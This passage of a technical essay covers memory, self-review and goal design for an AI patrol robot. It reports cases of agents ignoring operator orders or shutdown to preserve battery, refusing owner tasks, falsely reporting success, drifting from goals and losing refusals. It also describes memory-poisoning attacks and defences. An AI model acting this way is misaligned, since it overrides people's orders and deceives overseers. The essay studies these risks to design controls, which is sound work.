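Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of in-game hours since the system last retrieved the record, so it halves about every 138 hours. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the record when it is created. Relevance measures how close the record's embedding is to that of the current query. The system rescales all three to between 0 and 1, adds them with equal weight, and gives the model the highest-scoring records that fit in its context window.

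Suppose a guard told the patrol robot 720 hours ago to stop whenever a guard says so, even with a low battery, and the system hasn't retrieved that rule since. Its recency is 0.995^720, or about 0.03. If its importance is 1.0 and its relevance 0.6, both already rescaled, and recency stays as it is for simplicity, the rule scores

0.03 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.63.

A two-hour-old note about a failed docking, with importance 0.6 and relevance 0.8, scores

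0.99 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.39.

If there is room for both, no harm is done. But after a bad night with a dozen such notes, the rule may be left out. Even a relevance of 1.0 would raise its score only to 2.03. Each retrieval also resets a record's recency, so regularly used records stay near the top while a rule for a rare event sinks. Giving importance more weight would help the rule, but it would also help every other record that the model had rated highly.

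A rule can also disappear during a single long session. When the context fills up, many agents replace the older part with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a spending limit and later asked for something the rules forbade. The models never broke a rule that was still in the context, but after one summary they broke the rules 30 per cent of the time. This happened far more with rules specific to one organisation than with general safety norms, which the models often followed without being told. "Wait when a guard says so, even at 5 per cent charge" looks more like an organisation-specific rule.

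Later work with coding agents found a similar pattern. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that about one of the three rules in a programming task was missing after the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real users' sessions, summaries were about six times as likely to lose instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as they were to lose descriptions of what to build.

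Chen's remedy was to keep the rules outside the summary and reinsert them word for word after each one. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, while the models still carried out 99 per cent of permitted requests. Some models gave up a protected rule when a later message was presented as coming from the operator, so changes to such rules should arrive through a channel that ordinary messages can't imitate. This evidence comes from text agents, but a robot's reasoning model reads its rules in the same way. Software should include the rules on stopping in the model's input at every decision, so that they never depend on being retrieved from memory, and the stop function should work whether or not the model has read them.

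### Stale, false, planted and self-written records

A record that was correct when the robot wrote it can be wrong a week later. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested language models on a grid of ice and holes. They gave the models a note about every square, then changed some of the squares. The models could read an up-to-date list of the squares throughout. When the changed squares were clustered, GPT-4o, an old model, fell into a hole in 28.0 per cent of runs without notes and 74.4 per cent with them. Removing the notes that the model itself judged out of date reduced this to 31.6 per cent. The newer Qwen3.6-Plus was much less affected, falling in 8 per cent of runs without notes, 12 per cent with all the notes and 10 per cent with the outdated ones removed. But some models that reliably spotted outdated notes from text failed when they had to compare the notes with a picture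 of the same grid, which is closer to a robot's situation.

Limited evidence from physical robots suggests that updating an agent's memory helps it cope with change. In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) had a small wheeled robot learn where a blue block was in a cardboard maze, then swapped the block with a green one. With a fixed memory, the robot kept returning to the old spot. With GLOVE, it found the block again. GLOVE compares the result of each action with earlier results in the same situation. If the results are repeatedly unexpected, it tries the action again and replaces the old records. If repeating the action would be unsafe, it hides the old records and waits for new evidence. Updating also helps with maps. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that DynaMem, which revises its map as the robot moves, succeeded in 70 per cent of pick-and-drop attempts in changing surroundings, against 30 per cent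 for a system with a fixed map.

An outdated record can keep an agent from discovering that the record is wrong. In one of Yin and Du's simulations, an agent had a record that moving down led into a hole. The square later became safe, but an agent that simply overwrote old records with new ones never moved down in 381 actions, so it never found out. A patrol robot with a record that one charger is broken might never try that charger again, and might start guarding its route to the other one.

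An attacker can also plant false records to make the robot misbehave. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested planted memories on two text agents, and the attacks succeeded about half the time on average. General-purpose defences against malicious instructions gave incomplete protection. One reason is that retrieval ranks records by similarity and never checks whether they should be trusted (*The Price of Safety*, 2026). *Safety in Embodied AI* warns that a planted record could make a robot repeat the same unsafe movement, though this is a prediction, not a test result.

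The robot may also write instructions to itself. Liu and colleagues' office robot acquired its rule about refusing tasks on other floors during a nightly review (the next section covers how such reviews change goals). Summarising makes these instructions harder to recognise. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent's own summary can hide that a claim came from an untrusted web page. In the same way, a visitor's passing remark could become "policy: return to charger before answering calls", with nothing to show that it didn't come from a guard.

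### Controls and the evidence for them

The obvious first control is to record where each memory came from. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches a cryptographic signature to every record and keeps a graph of which records the model derived from which others, so a summary can't lose its sources. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured how much recording the origin helps. Six current models acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items for each model. Without a defence, the share of items that later caused a wrong action ranged from 2 to 93 per cent across the models. Labelling untrusted records for the model cut this share to 0–1 per cent for four models, but only to 15 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. When the surrounding software also stopped untrusted records from starting an action, the share fell to zero for five models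 and about 5 per cent for Llama.

Two weaker uses of the same idea failed in *Utility Under Attack* (2026). Screening records as they arrived rejected none of 360 false ones, and adding a trust term to the retrieval score did not work at any setting. A record's origin should therefore limit what the record can do, not just change its ranking. On the patrol robot, a note the robot wrote itself could suggest charging earlier but could never override a guard's "wait".

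With this protection, the assistant in Motwani's test had to involve the user in up to 14 per cent of requests even when nobody was attacking, mostly to confirm genuine facts from outside sources. Merging trusted and untrusted records made this worse, because the user's own statements then became untrusted and careful models asked the user to repeat them.

Expiry is less selective. Motwani deleted untrusted records after 20 sessions, which limits how long a planted record can stay in memory but also removed genuine facts that the assistant still needed. Regular deletion does not keep a memory accurate either. In one of Yin and Du's simulations, an agent that regularly wiped its memory succeeded in 12 of 40 episodes after the world changed, while one that checked suspicious records succeeded in 31. Expiry suits a note about a wet floor, but a rule on stopping should stay until an authorised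 person removes it.

The evidence for human review is limited. In Motwani's test, a program played the user who approved or rejected records. When it approved one bad record in ten, 4.7 per cent of the planted items succeeded on Llama, and when it approved half of them, 15.3 per cent did. Real guards reading a robot's notes at the end of a shift might do better or worse than the program, and a designer can't tell which from these figures.

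Rollback, which returns the memory to an earlier state or removes everything that came from a bad source, depends on a record of where each item came from. When Motwani withdrew the documents behind the planted items, all the items disappeared if the records had labels showing their origin. Without labels, 67 to 93 per cent of the planted items the models had saved remained. The test didn't measure how many good records were also removed, and it didn't involve a robot. Rollback also can't undo a delivery that the robot has already made to the wrong office. Because a robot might guard its memory files, the backup copies and the program that restores them belong on storage that the reasoning model can't write to.

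## Letting the agent review and change its own behaviour

A patrol robot that reaches its charger with 6 per cent of its battery left could plan a shorter next lap, write itself a note for later nights, or rewrite the program that chooses its route. It could also change its reward function to penalise a low battery more heavily, or make staying charged one of its goals. All of these are reflection, but a bad note is much easier to find and reverse than a bad goal.

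| What changes | Usual trigger | What the agent writes | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next attempt | A failed or stalled action | A new plan in the model's context | Nobody needs to, since the plan ends with the task |
| A stored lesson | The end of a task or shift | A sentence in a notes file | Anyone who can edit the file |
| A skill | Repeated failure at one step | Program code or new model weights | An engineer who kept the old version |
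| The reward function | Poor training results or a nightly review | A new scoring formula | An engineer, who may also have to retrain the robot |
| The standing goal | A review of the agent's purpose | A new mission | An authorised person, if the agent still accepts correction |

The risk rises down the table because each change affects more of the robot's later behaviour and takes longer to notice.

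### Written self-review and the next attempt

Written self-review in language-model agents largely began with *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes down what went wrong. The actor then tries again with the last few reviews in its context, and its weights never change. In a text-based household game, the evaluator was a simple rule that made the agent stop, write a review and restart if an action had produced the same response more than three times in a row or the agent had taken more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks with reviews, while one that restarted without them stopped improving after six or seven trials. The reviews mostly corrected one mistake, in which the agent acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up.

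A robot can't undo its mistakes by restarting, as an agent in a game can. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated arm to test whether current models detect and repair their own failures. Each of the 40 tasks contained a trap that the arm couldn't overcome by repeating the same action. In one, a thin card lay flat on a board, and the arm could grasp it only after sliding it over the edge.

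GPT-6 Astra solved 50 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and 86.7 per cent within three. Some of that gain could be luck, so the researchers also gave the retries to fresh agents with no record of the failure. On the tasks that restarted from the same scene, success rose from 45 to 62 per cent without the record and to 86 per cent with it, so the agents were learning from their failures.

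The agents were much worse at working out why they had failed. Revealing the hidden cause raised GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate from 29 to 71 per cent on the hardest traps. On two tasks where failure was hard to see, the agents claimed success in 85 per cent of their failed attempts. In most of the false claims by the two best models, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. For example, when Claude Opus 5.5 was lowering a cube into a box, a transparent lid stopped the arm early. The model concluded that the cube had reached the floor of the box, and later reported the cubes as "all resting flat and verified". Telling it to verify every condition raised its success rate only from 0 to 13 per cent, while telling it about the lid raised the rate to 88 per cent.

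A nightly review that starts from a false report will draw the wrong lesson. Better instructions help somewhat. Xie and colleagues told GPT-6.1 Sol to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements, recheck finished steps and change something physical on each retry. With these instructions, its success rate within three attempts rose from 75 to 90 per cent, and its rate of false claims fell from 22 to 14 per cent.

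### Lessons and skills on physical robots

Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) studied stored lessons in isolation in *RobotUse*. Between attempts, a language model called the refiner edits a playbook of written advice, such as "look at the original stack again before declaring the job finished". It can't change the model's weights or the code that moves the arm. On a real Franka arm, the agent revised its playbook until it first put a cube in a tray. With that playbook, it stacked one cube on another on its first attempt and pressed a button on its second. The researchers froze the playbook after the first success on each task, and the robot then succeeded in all 25 trials of each.

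Those results are excellent for three simple tasks, but they compare the agent with fine-tuned motor models, not with the same agent without a playbook, so they don't show how much the lessons contributed. In simulation, the agent's successes rose from 19 to 22 out of 40 tasks over four versions of the playbook, but the lessons came from those same tasks.

Changing a skill goes further, because the robot then runs new code. In Lu, Wu and colleagues' *ASPIRE* (2026), a coding agent reads a detailed record of a failed run, finds the step that failed and rewrites the program. In one simulated case, the robot could see a radio on a table but never reached it, because each position it chose was too close to the table's edge. The agent wrote a routine that tries approaches from several angles. Such a routine enters the skill library only after a fresh agent reproduces the success.

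Lu and colleagues gave three skills learned in simulation to an agent programming a real two-armed robot. With these skills, the agent lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 13, and opened and pushed a drawer in 11, up from 0. It placed a bowl on a plate every time with or without them. On the same robot, another agent learned to turn a Rubik's Cube as it went, cutting the time per turn from about 17 minutes to 3 over three attempts. A person reset the scene between attempts. Nobody retests a skill after it enters the library, so an outdated one can stay in use, which matters more in a building than in a laboratory.

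A skill can also be in the weights. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, had a robot retrain itself during the task. It proposes several actions, scores them in advance and carries out the best. Later it looks back and gives each action a new score s between 0 and 100, which becomes a reward

r = 2s/100 − 1.

Suppose the robot put a small block in the only compartment that would fit a large box. The choice looked fine at the time, but in hindsight it scores 10, so r = −0.8 and training makes it less likely. On a real arm, the share of objects the robot fitted into a cupboard rose from 13.1 to 40.6 per cent, although only 13.4 per cent ended up in the right compartment. In simulated household tasks, success rose from 10.4 to 33.7 per cent. On some tasks, retraining without the advance scoring did worse than no reflection, because the robot was learning from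 poorly chosen actions. Nobody can read the change in the weights like a note, so undoing it requires a saved copy of the earlier weights.

### When the agent rewrites its reward

Language models already write reward functions for robots that learn by trial and error. In *RF-Agent* (2026), the model receives the current function with its training results and writes a new version meant to score better on the task. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes an agent that decides, after failed simulation runs, whether to revise the reward or collect more demonstrations. The results vary a good deal. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average candidate fails, so a designer has to generate many and pick the best.

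Picking the best reward function requires a measure of success that changing the reward can't alter. If the patrol robot gives itself more points for a full battery and then judges the change by its points, the change will look like an improvement. A count of checked doors from the building's own sensors would show whether the robot was patrolling better. Running the new function in a sandbox, as in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), restricts what its code can do but doesn't show that it rewards the right behaviour.

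### Sophia, an agent that supervises itself

*Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, December 2025) combines most of these kinds of reflection in one design. It borrows the distinction in psychology between System 1, which here handles perception and action, and System 2, which reasons slowly. It then adds a "System 3", which supervises both, chooses goals and decides what counts as a reward.

Suppose Sophia starts failing at a task because a website has changed. The reward module signals the drop, and System 3 checks the self-model for a missing ability. It then sets a goal, such as learning the new interface. Several language-model workers propose partial plans, which form a branching tree, and each branch gets an estimated value. In the thought audit, another language model, the "guardian", checks every branch for logic and safety, deletes unsound branches and corrects minor faults. System 2 turns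 the winning plan into steps, and System 1 carries them out. Afterwards, System 3 compares the result with its prediction and saves the successful reasoning in long-term memory.

A self-model is a record of an agent's abilities and internal state. Sophia's self-model also holds five fixed "creed" sentences. When Sophia learned to extract text from scanned documents, it added this to its list of abilities. The patrol robot's self-model might record that its left wheel slips on wet tiles and that its battery holds 82 per cent of its original charge. Sun and colleagues call their agent "self-aware", but a record like this is not evidence of consciousness, and their experiment didn't test for it.

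The mixed reward combines success at external tasks with intrinsic rewards for curiosity, mastery and coherence. A weight β sets the balance, and System 3 chooses β itself. As a simple weighted average, this would be

R = β · R(external) + (1 − β) · R(intrinsic).

Say a user's request earns 1 external point and a self-chosen study session earns 1 intrinsic point. In one recorded episode Sophia set β to 0.68, which would make the request worth 0.68 and the study 0.32. If it lowered β to 0.4, studying would win, and no creed sentence would have changed. (In the prototype the rewards were written sentences, so the arithmetic illustrates the design and not the experiment.)

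Sun and colleagues describe a 24-hour web deployment in their introduction, but their results cover 36 hours. Their agent, Sophia, worked in an offline browser with a simulated user and had no robot body. On recurring problems it needed about 80 per cent fewer reasoning steps from the second encounter onwards, because it reused the stored plan. First-attempt success on hard tasks (more than eight steps) rose from 20 to 60 per cent. During one six-hour period when the user was idle, it completed 13 self-generated tasks, including reorganising its memory.

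The researchers call this a small exploratory study, and they didn't test versions with parts removed. Even without System 3, a plain memory of successful plans might explain much of the improvement.

### Can an agent audit itself?

Sun and colleagues also argue that self-audit helps alignment, because an agent that inspects its own decisions can correct bad incentives before they cause harm. An internal auditor has the advantage of reading a plan before the agent acts on it. But Sophia's guardian is part of the same System 3 that chooses the goals and sets β. If System 3 overvalues the agent's own continuation, the guardian may overvalue it too.

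Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured a related weakness in ten language models. The models rated an action's risk or correctness more leniently directly after appearing to have taken it themselves than in a new conversation. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a planted malicious instruction when it looked like their own work. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the leniency. Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the leniency came mainly from the action's place in the conversation.

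That suggests sending each plan to the guardian in a fresh context, which would be an easy improvement. It wouldn't remove mistakes that both copies make, such as mistaking a transparent lid for the floor of a box. New evidence is more useful for catching those. Hong and colleagues' reviewers began as copies of the model they reviewed, yet they helped, probably because they also received the actual result of each action. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), a separate model watched video from a real two-armed robot and sent the robot corrections when it failed. The success rate rose by 20.6 or 23.8 percentage points, depending on how the corrections reached the robot. However, these tests concern clumsy robots and give little reason to expect self-audit to catch an agent whose goal had changed.

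### Goal drift

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal. Not every change of plan counts as drift. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent fixing a login fault. Updating a related security library is still part of the job, but moving on to unrelated database work is drift.

Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) measured drift in a simulated trading game and found some in every agent tested. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the game with newer models. The agent had to maximise profit while messages urged it to cut emissions instead. They scored drift at each step as

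GD = 0.5 − 0.5 · (S − M)/T,

where S is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total. With 80 of 100 dollars in the right stocks and 20 in the wrong ones, GD is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift.

Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a game that GPT-4o-mini had already steered off course, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. A robot's nightly review also begins with a history of earlier decisions, so the robot could repeat one week's bad decisions in the next.

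Two other tests are more relevant to instrumental goals and correction. In one, the agent had to cut emissions temporarily as a means to an end, then return to pursuing profit. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recognised that the goal had changed back and invested new money correctly, but they left the existing investments in place. A patrol robot could similarly keep skipping the third floor after a power shortage had ended. In the other test, the researchers replaced the goal halfway through by editing the original instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. All these models are now well behind the best, and none was controlling a robot.

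*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the model's later contexts. In binding drift, the goal is present, but the model loses track of which object it refers to. Repeating "check the fire door" would help a robot that has lost the instruction, but not one that is checking the wrong door.

An agent can also become less cautious while its task stays the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming work. Its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. When models retrained themselves on tasks they had invented, their safety scores declined gradually over 200 steps.

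### Controlling what the agent may change

The patrol robot can safely replan on its own. It can also safely write notes if software tracks their origin and people can roll them back. Its mission and its rules on stopping belong in files that the reasoning model can read but not edit. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends reminders of the goal during long tasks, which may also help. Fixing the mission gives only partial protection, since Liu and colleagues' office robot kept its ultimate goal while its nightly review changed the lower-level rewards.

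Designers can limit the size of each change. *LaGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) limits the bonus that a model's written reviews can add to a simulated robot's reward. But small changes add up. A robot that may raise its charging threshold by 2 percentage points a night can go from 20 to 50 per cent in 15 nights. Designers should also limit the total difference from the last version a person approved.

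New skills need approval from outside the agent that wrote them. Lu and colleagues' fresh verifier is a good start, but it should also check for forbidden behaviour, because a routine that forces a locked door open would pass a test that checks only whether the door opened. For changes to the reward or the mission, a person should see the old and new versions side by side, along with results on a measure the agent can't edit.

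A version history makes it possible to undo an approved change. *MLREF* (2026) builds reward functions from separate modules and can return to an earlier combination when a merge fails. On a robot, each saved version should include the notes, skills, reward function and weights, because restoring only an earlier reward function doesn't remove what the robot learned under the later one.

After any lasting change, the designer should freeze the new version and test it again before it goes back to work, as Lee and colleagues did with their playbook. The tests must cover more than the skill that changed, as Shao and colleagues' coding agent shows. The patrol robot's tests should include an order to wait at 5 per cent charge. Some should start from the robot's real history, because Menon and colleagues' models looked reliable until they inherited a bad history. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic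 AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no accepted criterion for separating drift from sensible adaptation, so before the robot starts revising itself, the designer has to write down which changes would count as failures.

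## Choosing where the agent's goals come from

When a patrol robot has checked every door and has no new orders, what it does next depends on where its goals come from. The designer can have people set every goal through direct commands, or write a standing mission and let the robot find tasks that serve it. The designer can also build in an intrinsic reward. A reward for novelty makes the robot curious. A reward for keeping quantities such as charge and motor temperature within a range imitates homeostasis, the process by which an animal's body regulates conditions such as its temperature. Another option is to describe a personality in a few sentences and have a language model work out what such a character would want.

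| Source of goals | What the robot does with no new order | Why it charges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | Waits | To finish the current command | Somebody has to think of every task |
| Standing mission | Looks for tasks that serve the mission | To go on serving the mission | If the mission has no end, continuing always helps |
| Curiosity | Explores whatever it can't yet predict | To go on exploring | Interesting places may be private or dangerous |
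| Homeostasis | Attends to the need furthest from its range | Charge itself earns reward | Needs compete with people's orders |
| Personality | Whatever the model thinks the character would do | Depends on what the model infers | Nobody can read the goals off the description |

Commands are the easiest source of goals to control because each one ends. They don't remove the risk, since Palisade Research's robot dog had only been ordered to patrol when its model acted against shutdown. Commands also require someone to give them, and Liu and colleagues mention a planetary rover that meets unexpected terrain and can't wait for instructions from Earth.

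Curiosity gives a robot something to do in such cases. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun describes curiosity in terms of prediction, saying that a system that can estimate how reliable its predictions are should try actions whose outcomes are uncertain, then correct its model. Infants of about eight months do this when they throw toys off a highchair and watch them fall. A patrol robot rewarded for the same behavior would open a cupboard it had never seen inside, even if nobody wanted it opened.

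Some intrinsic rewards lead an agent to protect itself even though they include no term for survival. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Maximum Occupancy Principle, under which an agent seeks the greatest variety of future actions and states. The agent avoids dying because death would end that variety. In simulations, these agents wander when they have plenty of energy and go straight to food when they run low. A robot rewarded for keeping many future actions available may therefore recharge itself even if the reward has no battery term.

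### How the weights settle a conflict

Liu and colleagues write the robot's total reward as a sum:

R(total) = R(extrinsic) + R(intrinsic).

The extrinsic part comes from the task and the surroundings, for instance from reaching a location. Putting a weight on each part shows what the designer is deciding:

R(total) = wₑ · R(extrinsic) + wᵢ · R(intrinsic).

For the intrinsic part, take the homeostatic reward that Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, use for simulated agents:

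r = β · (D before − D after).

The drive, D, measures how far the agent is from its set point, the level it tries to maintain, and β is a scaling constant. Suppose the patrol robot's set point is 80 per cent charge, D is the square of the distance from it, and β is 1. Charging from 30 to 50 per cent then gives a reward of 0.5² − 0.3² = 0.16. Charging from 60 to 80 per cent gives 0.04, so the same amount of electricity brings four times the reward when the battery is emptier. Charging beyond 80 per cent gives a negative reward.

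Now a guard orders the robot, at 30 per cent, to check a door on the fifth floor. Obeying earns 1 extrinsic point and uses 20 per cent of the battery's capacity, which changes D from 0.25 to 0.49. The two options score

obey: wₑ − 0.24 · wᵢ

charge: 0.16 · wᵢ.

With both weights at 1, obeying scores 0.76 and charging scores 0.16, so the robot obeys. If the designer raises wᵢ to 3, charging scores higher, by 0.48 to 0.28. At 60 per cent charge, the robot would obey even with wᵢ at 3, by 0.64 to 0.12.

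That may be what the designer wants for a door check, but the robot uses the same sum to decide whether to obey when the guard says "wait here". Suppose waiting earns 1 point and uses almost no power. At 10 per cent charge, going to charge earns 0.72 points if wᵢ is 3, so the robot waits. If wᵢ is 5, charging earns 1.2 points and the robot leaves. Other terms in a weighted sum can outweigh any order, so a designer who wants "wait" to hold at any battery level has to enforce it outside the reward.

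The robot in this example plans only one step ahead. A robot that plans further ahead will also consider the orders it couldn't carry out with an empty battery, so it may choose to charge even when wᵢ is zero.

Another method is to let the most urgent need set the goal. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) describes a physical robot, Reachy, with simulated thirst, hunger and curiosity. The software picks the need furthest from its set point, and the robot makes a babbling sound. By trial and error, a person learns whether to offer it a drink, a cookie or a toy teddy. An order can't set the robot's goal unless obeying is one of its needs, though a person still controls the things that satisfy it.

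### PEPA, a robot with a described personality

PEPA, Liu and colleagues' office robot from March 2026, has three layers of software. The top layer uses Qwen3-235B, a large language model running in the cloud, to carry out the nightly review. The model works from the robot's personality, its memories, and a description of its abilities and state. It might, for example, change the intrinsic reward to give resting more weight or to penalise exploration when the battery is low. PEPA has no fixed wₑ and wᵢ, so this review effectively sets the balance between orders and needs.

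The middle layer chooses actions by their total reward. To produce training examples, a language model searches a tree of possible actions and decides which branch to explore next by the score

Q(s, a) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q is the estimated value of action a in state s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a there. The second term favours actions that the search has tried less often, and c sets how strongly. The search takes several seconds per decision, so a much smaller model learned to imitate its results and runs on the robot.

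The bottom layer senses, moves and records. It splits a lift ride into four stages: calling the lift, waiting, entering and selecting a floor, and leaving and working out where the robot is. The robot, a Unitree Go2-W, completed all ten of its test runs on stairs.

Liu and colleagues compared the design with two simpler ones in simulation.

| Design | Time per decision | Calls to the cloud per day | Average survival on day 3 |
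|---|---|---|---|
| Large model makes every decision in the cloud | 25.64 s | 320.6 | 24 h |
| Small model does everything on the robot | 3.54 s | 0 | 2.85 h |
| PEPA | 0.15 s | 1 | 24 h |

The all-cloud robot would spend over two hours a day waiting for decisions, at 25.64 seconds a call. The small model was faster but couldn't learn from its reviews. PEPA's division of labor also helps an overseer, who can read one list of goals and one set of reward changes each evening before they take effect. The small model doesn't explain the individual actions it picks.

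PEPA's 24 hours covers all five personalities (Lazy, Playful, Cautious, Working and Curious), every one of which had run flat on day 1.

### What reflection added to the Working personality

The Working personality is the most useful one to examine because its description is all about service. Its three sentences describe a robot dog that diligently carries out its owner's instructions, stands by when it has no task, and aims to be efficient and reliable, not entertaining. Although the description doesn't mention survival, the first review had the robot checking its battery after each action and budgeting energy for the return journey. The second produced the written rule about refusing tasks on other floors, even though the robot was meant to follow instructions diligently.

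The designers had built in much of this self-preservation. An empty battery ended the simulated day. The extrinsic rewards included one for self-preservation from the start, and the reviewing model was told how often robots had run out of battery away from home. The reviewing model's instructions also included a sample goal for a battery below 30 per cent: "Return to base immediately and ignore other commands." Working's 30 per cent threshold on day 2 may be copied from that example.

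The language model added more before any review, when it wrote the ultimate goals from the personality descriptions. All five goals refer to health, safety, risk or endurance. Lazy's, for instance, includes "staying healthy", which its description doesn't mention. Reflection then added the ranking of safe return above tasks, the specific refusal and, later, the 25 per cent threshold for going home. A designer who wants a different result could start by changing the sample goal and the self-preservation reward.

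The refusal may be sensible. A robot stuck on the fifth floor with a flat battery can't help anyone, and if it says beforehand that it can't get there and back, the owner can send somebody else. But the published goals contain no exception for an owner who understands the risk and tells the robot to go anyway.

Liu and colleagues also tested the conflict directly by ordering each personality to explore while its battery was low, in ten trials each. The Working personality explored in six trials and rested in three, while Playful explored in eight. With so few trials, that difference could easily be chance, but Working didn't always follow the order, even though its description stressed carrying out instructions.

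Survival also doesn't show how well the robots served their users. In the simulator each action used a fixed amount of charge, and a robot that stayed on its charger all day would have got a perfect survival score. Lazy's share of resting rose from 14.5 per cent of its actions on day 1 to 49.8 per cent on day 3, which fits its personality but also shows how easily a robot can survive by doing less. Liu and colleagues didn't report how many requests each personality completed or whether users were satisfied. They chose a simulator because long physical trials were costly and risky. The real robot ran the policy from day 3 but didn't go through the three days of failure and review. Three days is also too short to show whether the goals would settle or become more cautious every night.

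### The case for giving robots needs

PEPA treats self-preservation as a practical requirement, but some researchers think it should be the foundation of an agent's goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals doesn't settle "whose goals?" They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own "meta-goal", as living things do. They describe feelings as the way an organism with a mind experiences the state of its body. A machine that regulated its body similarly might acquire an equivalent of feelings, and with it a reason to care about what it does. They suggest building such machines from soft materials with many sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes the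 central requirement as the robot's ability to sense threats to its own existence.

Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include Damasio, extend the argument from meaning to care for others. Their agent is vulnerable, because the world can damage its sensors, motors and decision-making, and mortal, because some states leave it permanently unable to act. To survive for long, it needs to keep many future options open and understand what can close them. Other agents can help with this, so their welfare becomes useful to it, and it may come to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. Experience of irreversible damage should also make it wary of drastic actions, including those that would harm people.

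The step from self-interest to care is the weakest in this argument, and Yoshida and Man's simulations show why. They modelled an experiment in which two monkeys sit on either side of a mesh and only one can reach food. At each step the simulated owner of the food can eat it or pass it over. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when it has eaten and 3.0 when it is hungry. When the owner's reward depended only on its own hunger, it rarely passed any food. Letting it observe the partner's hunger made little difference. It began to share only when the researchers added half the partner's drive to its own:

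D = D(own) + 0.5 · D(partner).

Feeding a hungry partner then lowers D by about 1.5, half as much as when a hungry agent feeds itself. An owner that couldn't see the partner's state often passed food just in case, while one that could see it passed food when the partner needed it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this kind of result to support their view, because it shows that a robot can acquire care when its drive is extended to others. But the researchers built that care in. It didn't arise from the agent's own vulnerability, even though a partner's starvation ended the simulation for both. In another version, the owner learned to infer the partner's hunger from outward expressions by assuming that they worked like its own. A robot can't assume that about a guard, whose body has nothing like a battery.

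Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction." They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people, but both claims are conjectures. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents were willing to share food, but they had no off switch, so the experiment did not test whether they would accept being shut down. Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition of mortality adds to the problem, because a state can be terminal from the agent's own point of view even if outsiders could repair some of its parts. A robot that has been switched off cannot restart itself, so it might treat being switched off for the night as much the same as death.

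Bengio and colleagues foresaw that well-intentioned people might give AI a self-preservation goal simply to make it more human-like, which they consider dangerous. Their concern applies especially to homeostatic robots, because homeostasis makes self-preservation a final goal that remains even if the task is cancelled.

### LeCun's fixed costs

LeCun has proposed giving a machine needs that it can't rewrite. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design with six modules, including a world model that predicts the results of actions and a cost module that measures the agent's discomfort as a single number. One part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers things such as damage, wasted energy and violations of built-in rules. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent picks the actions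 that should keep the cost lowest over the long run.

LeCun's position paper suggests a fuller version of the proposal, with costs for low energy, pain and dangerous heat, and rewards for curiosity, human company and the joy of people nearby. It also requires that the intrinsic cost never change, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes points out that hunger, pain and curiosity all give the machine reasons to seek control. If people might decline to recharge it, it has a reason to talk them into it or to make sure it doesn't need to ask. Removing the three drives wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and because ordinary goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive. Treating the machine kindly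 wouldn't help either unless it valued kindness as an end in itself.

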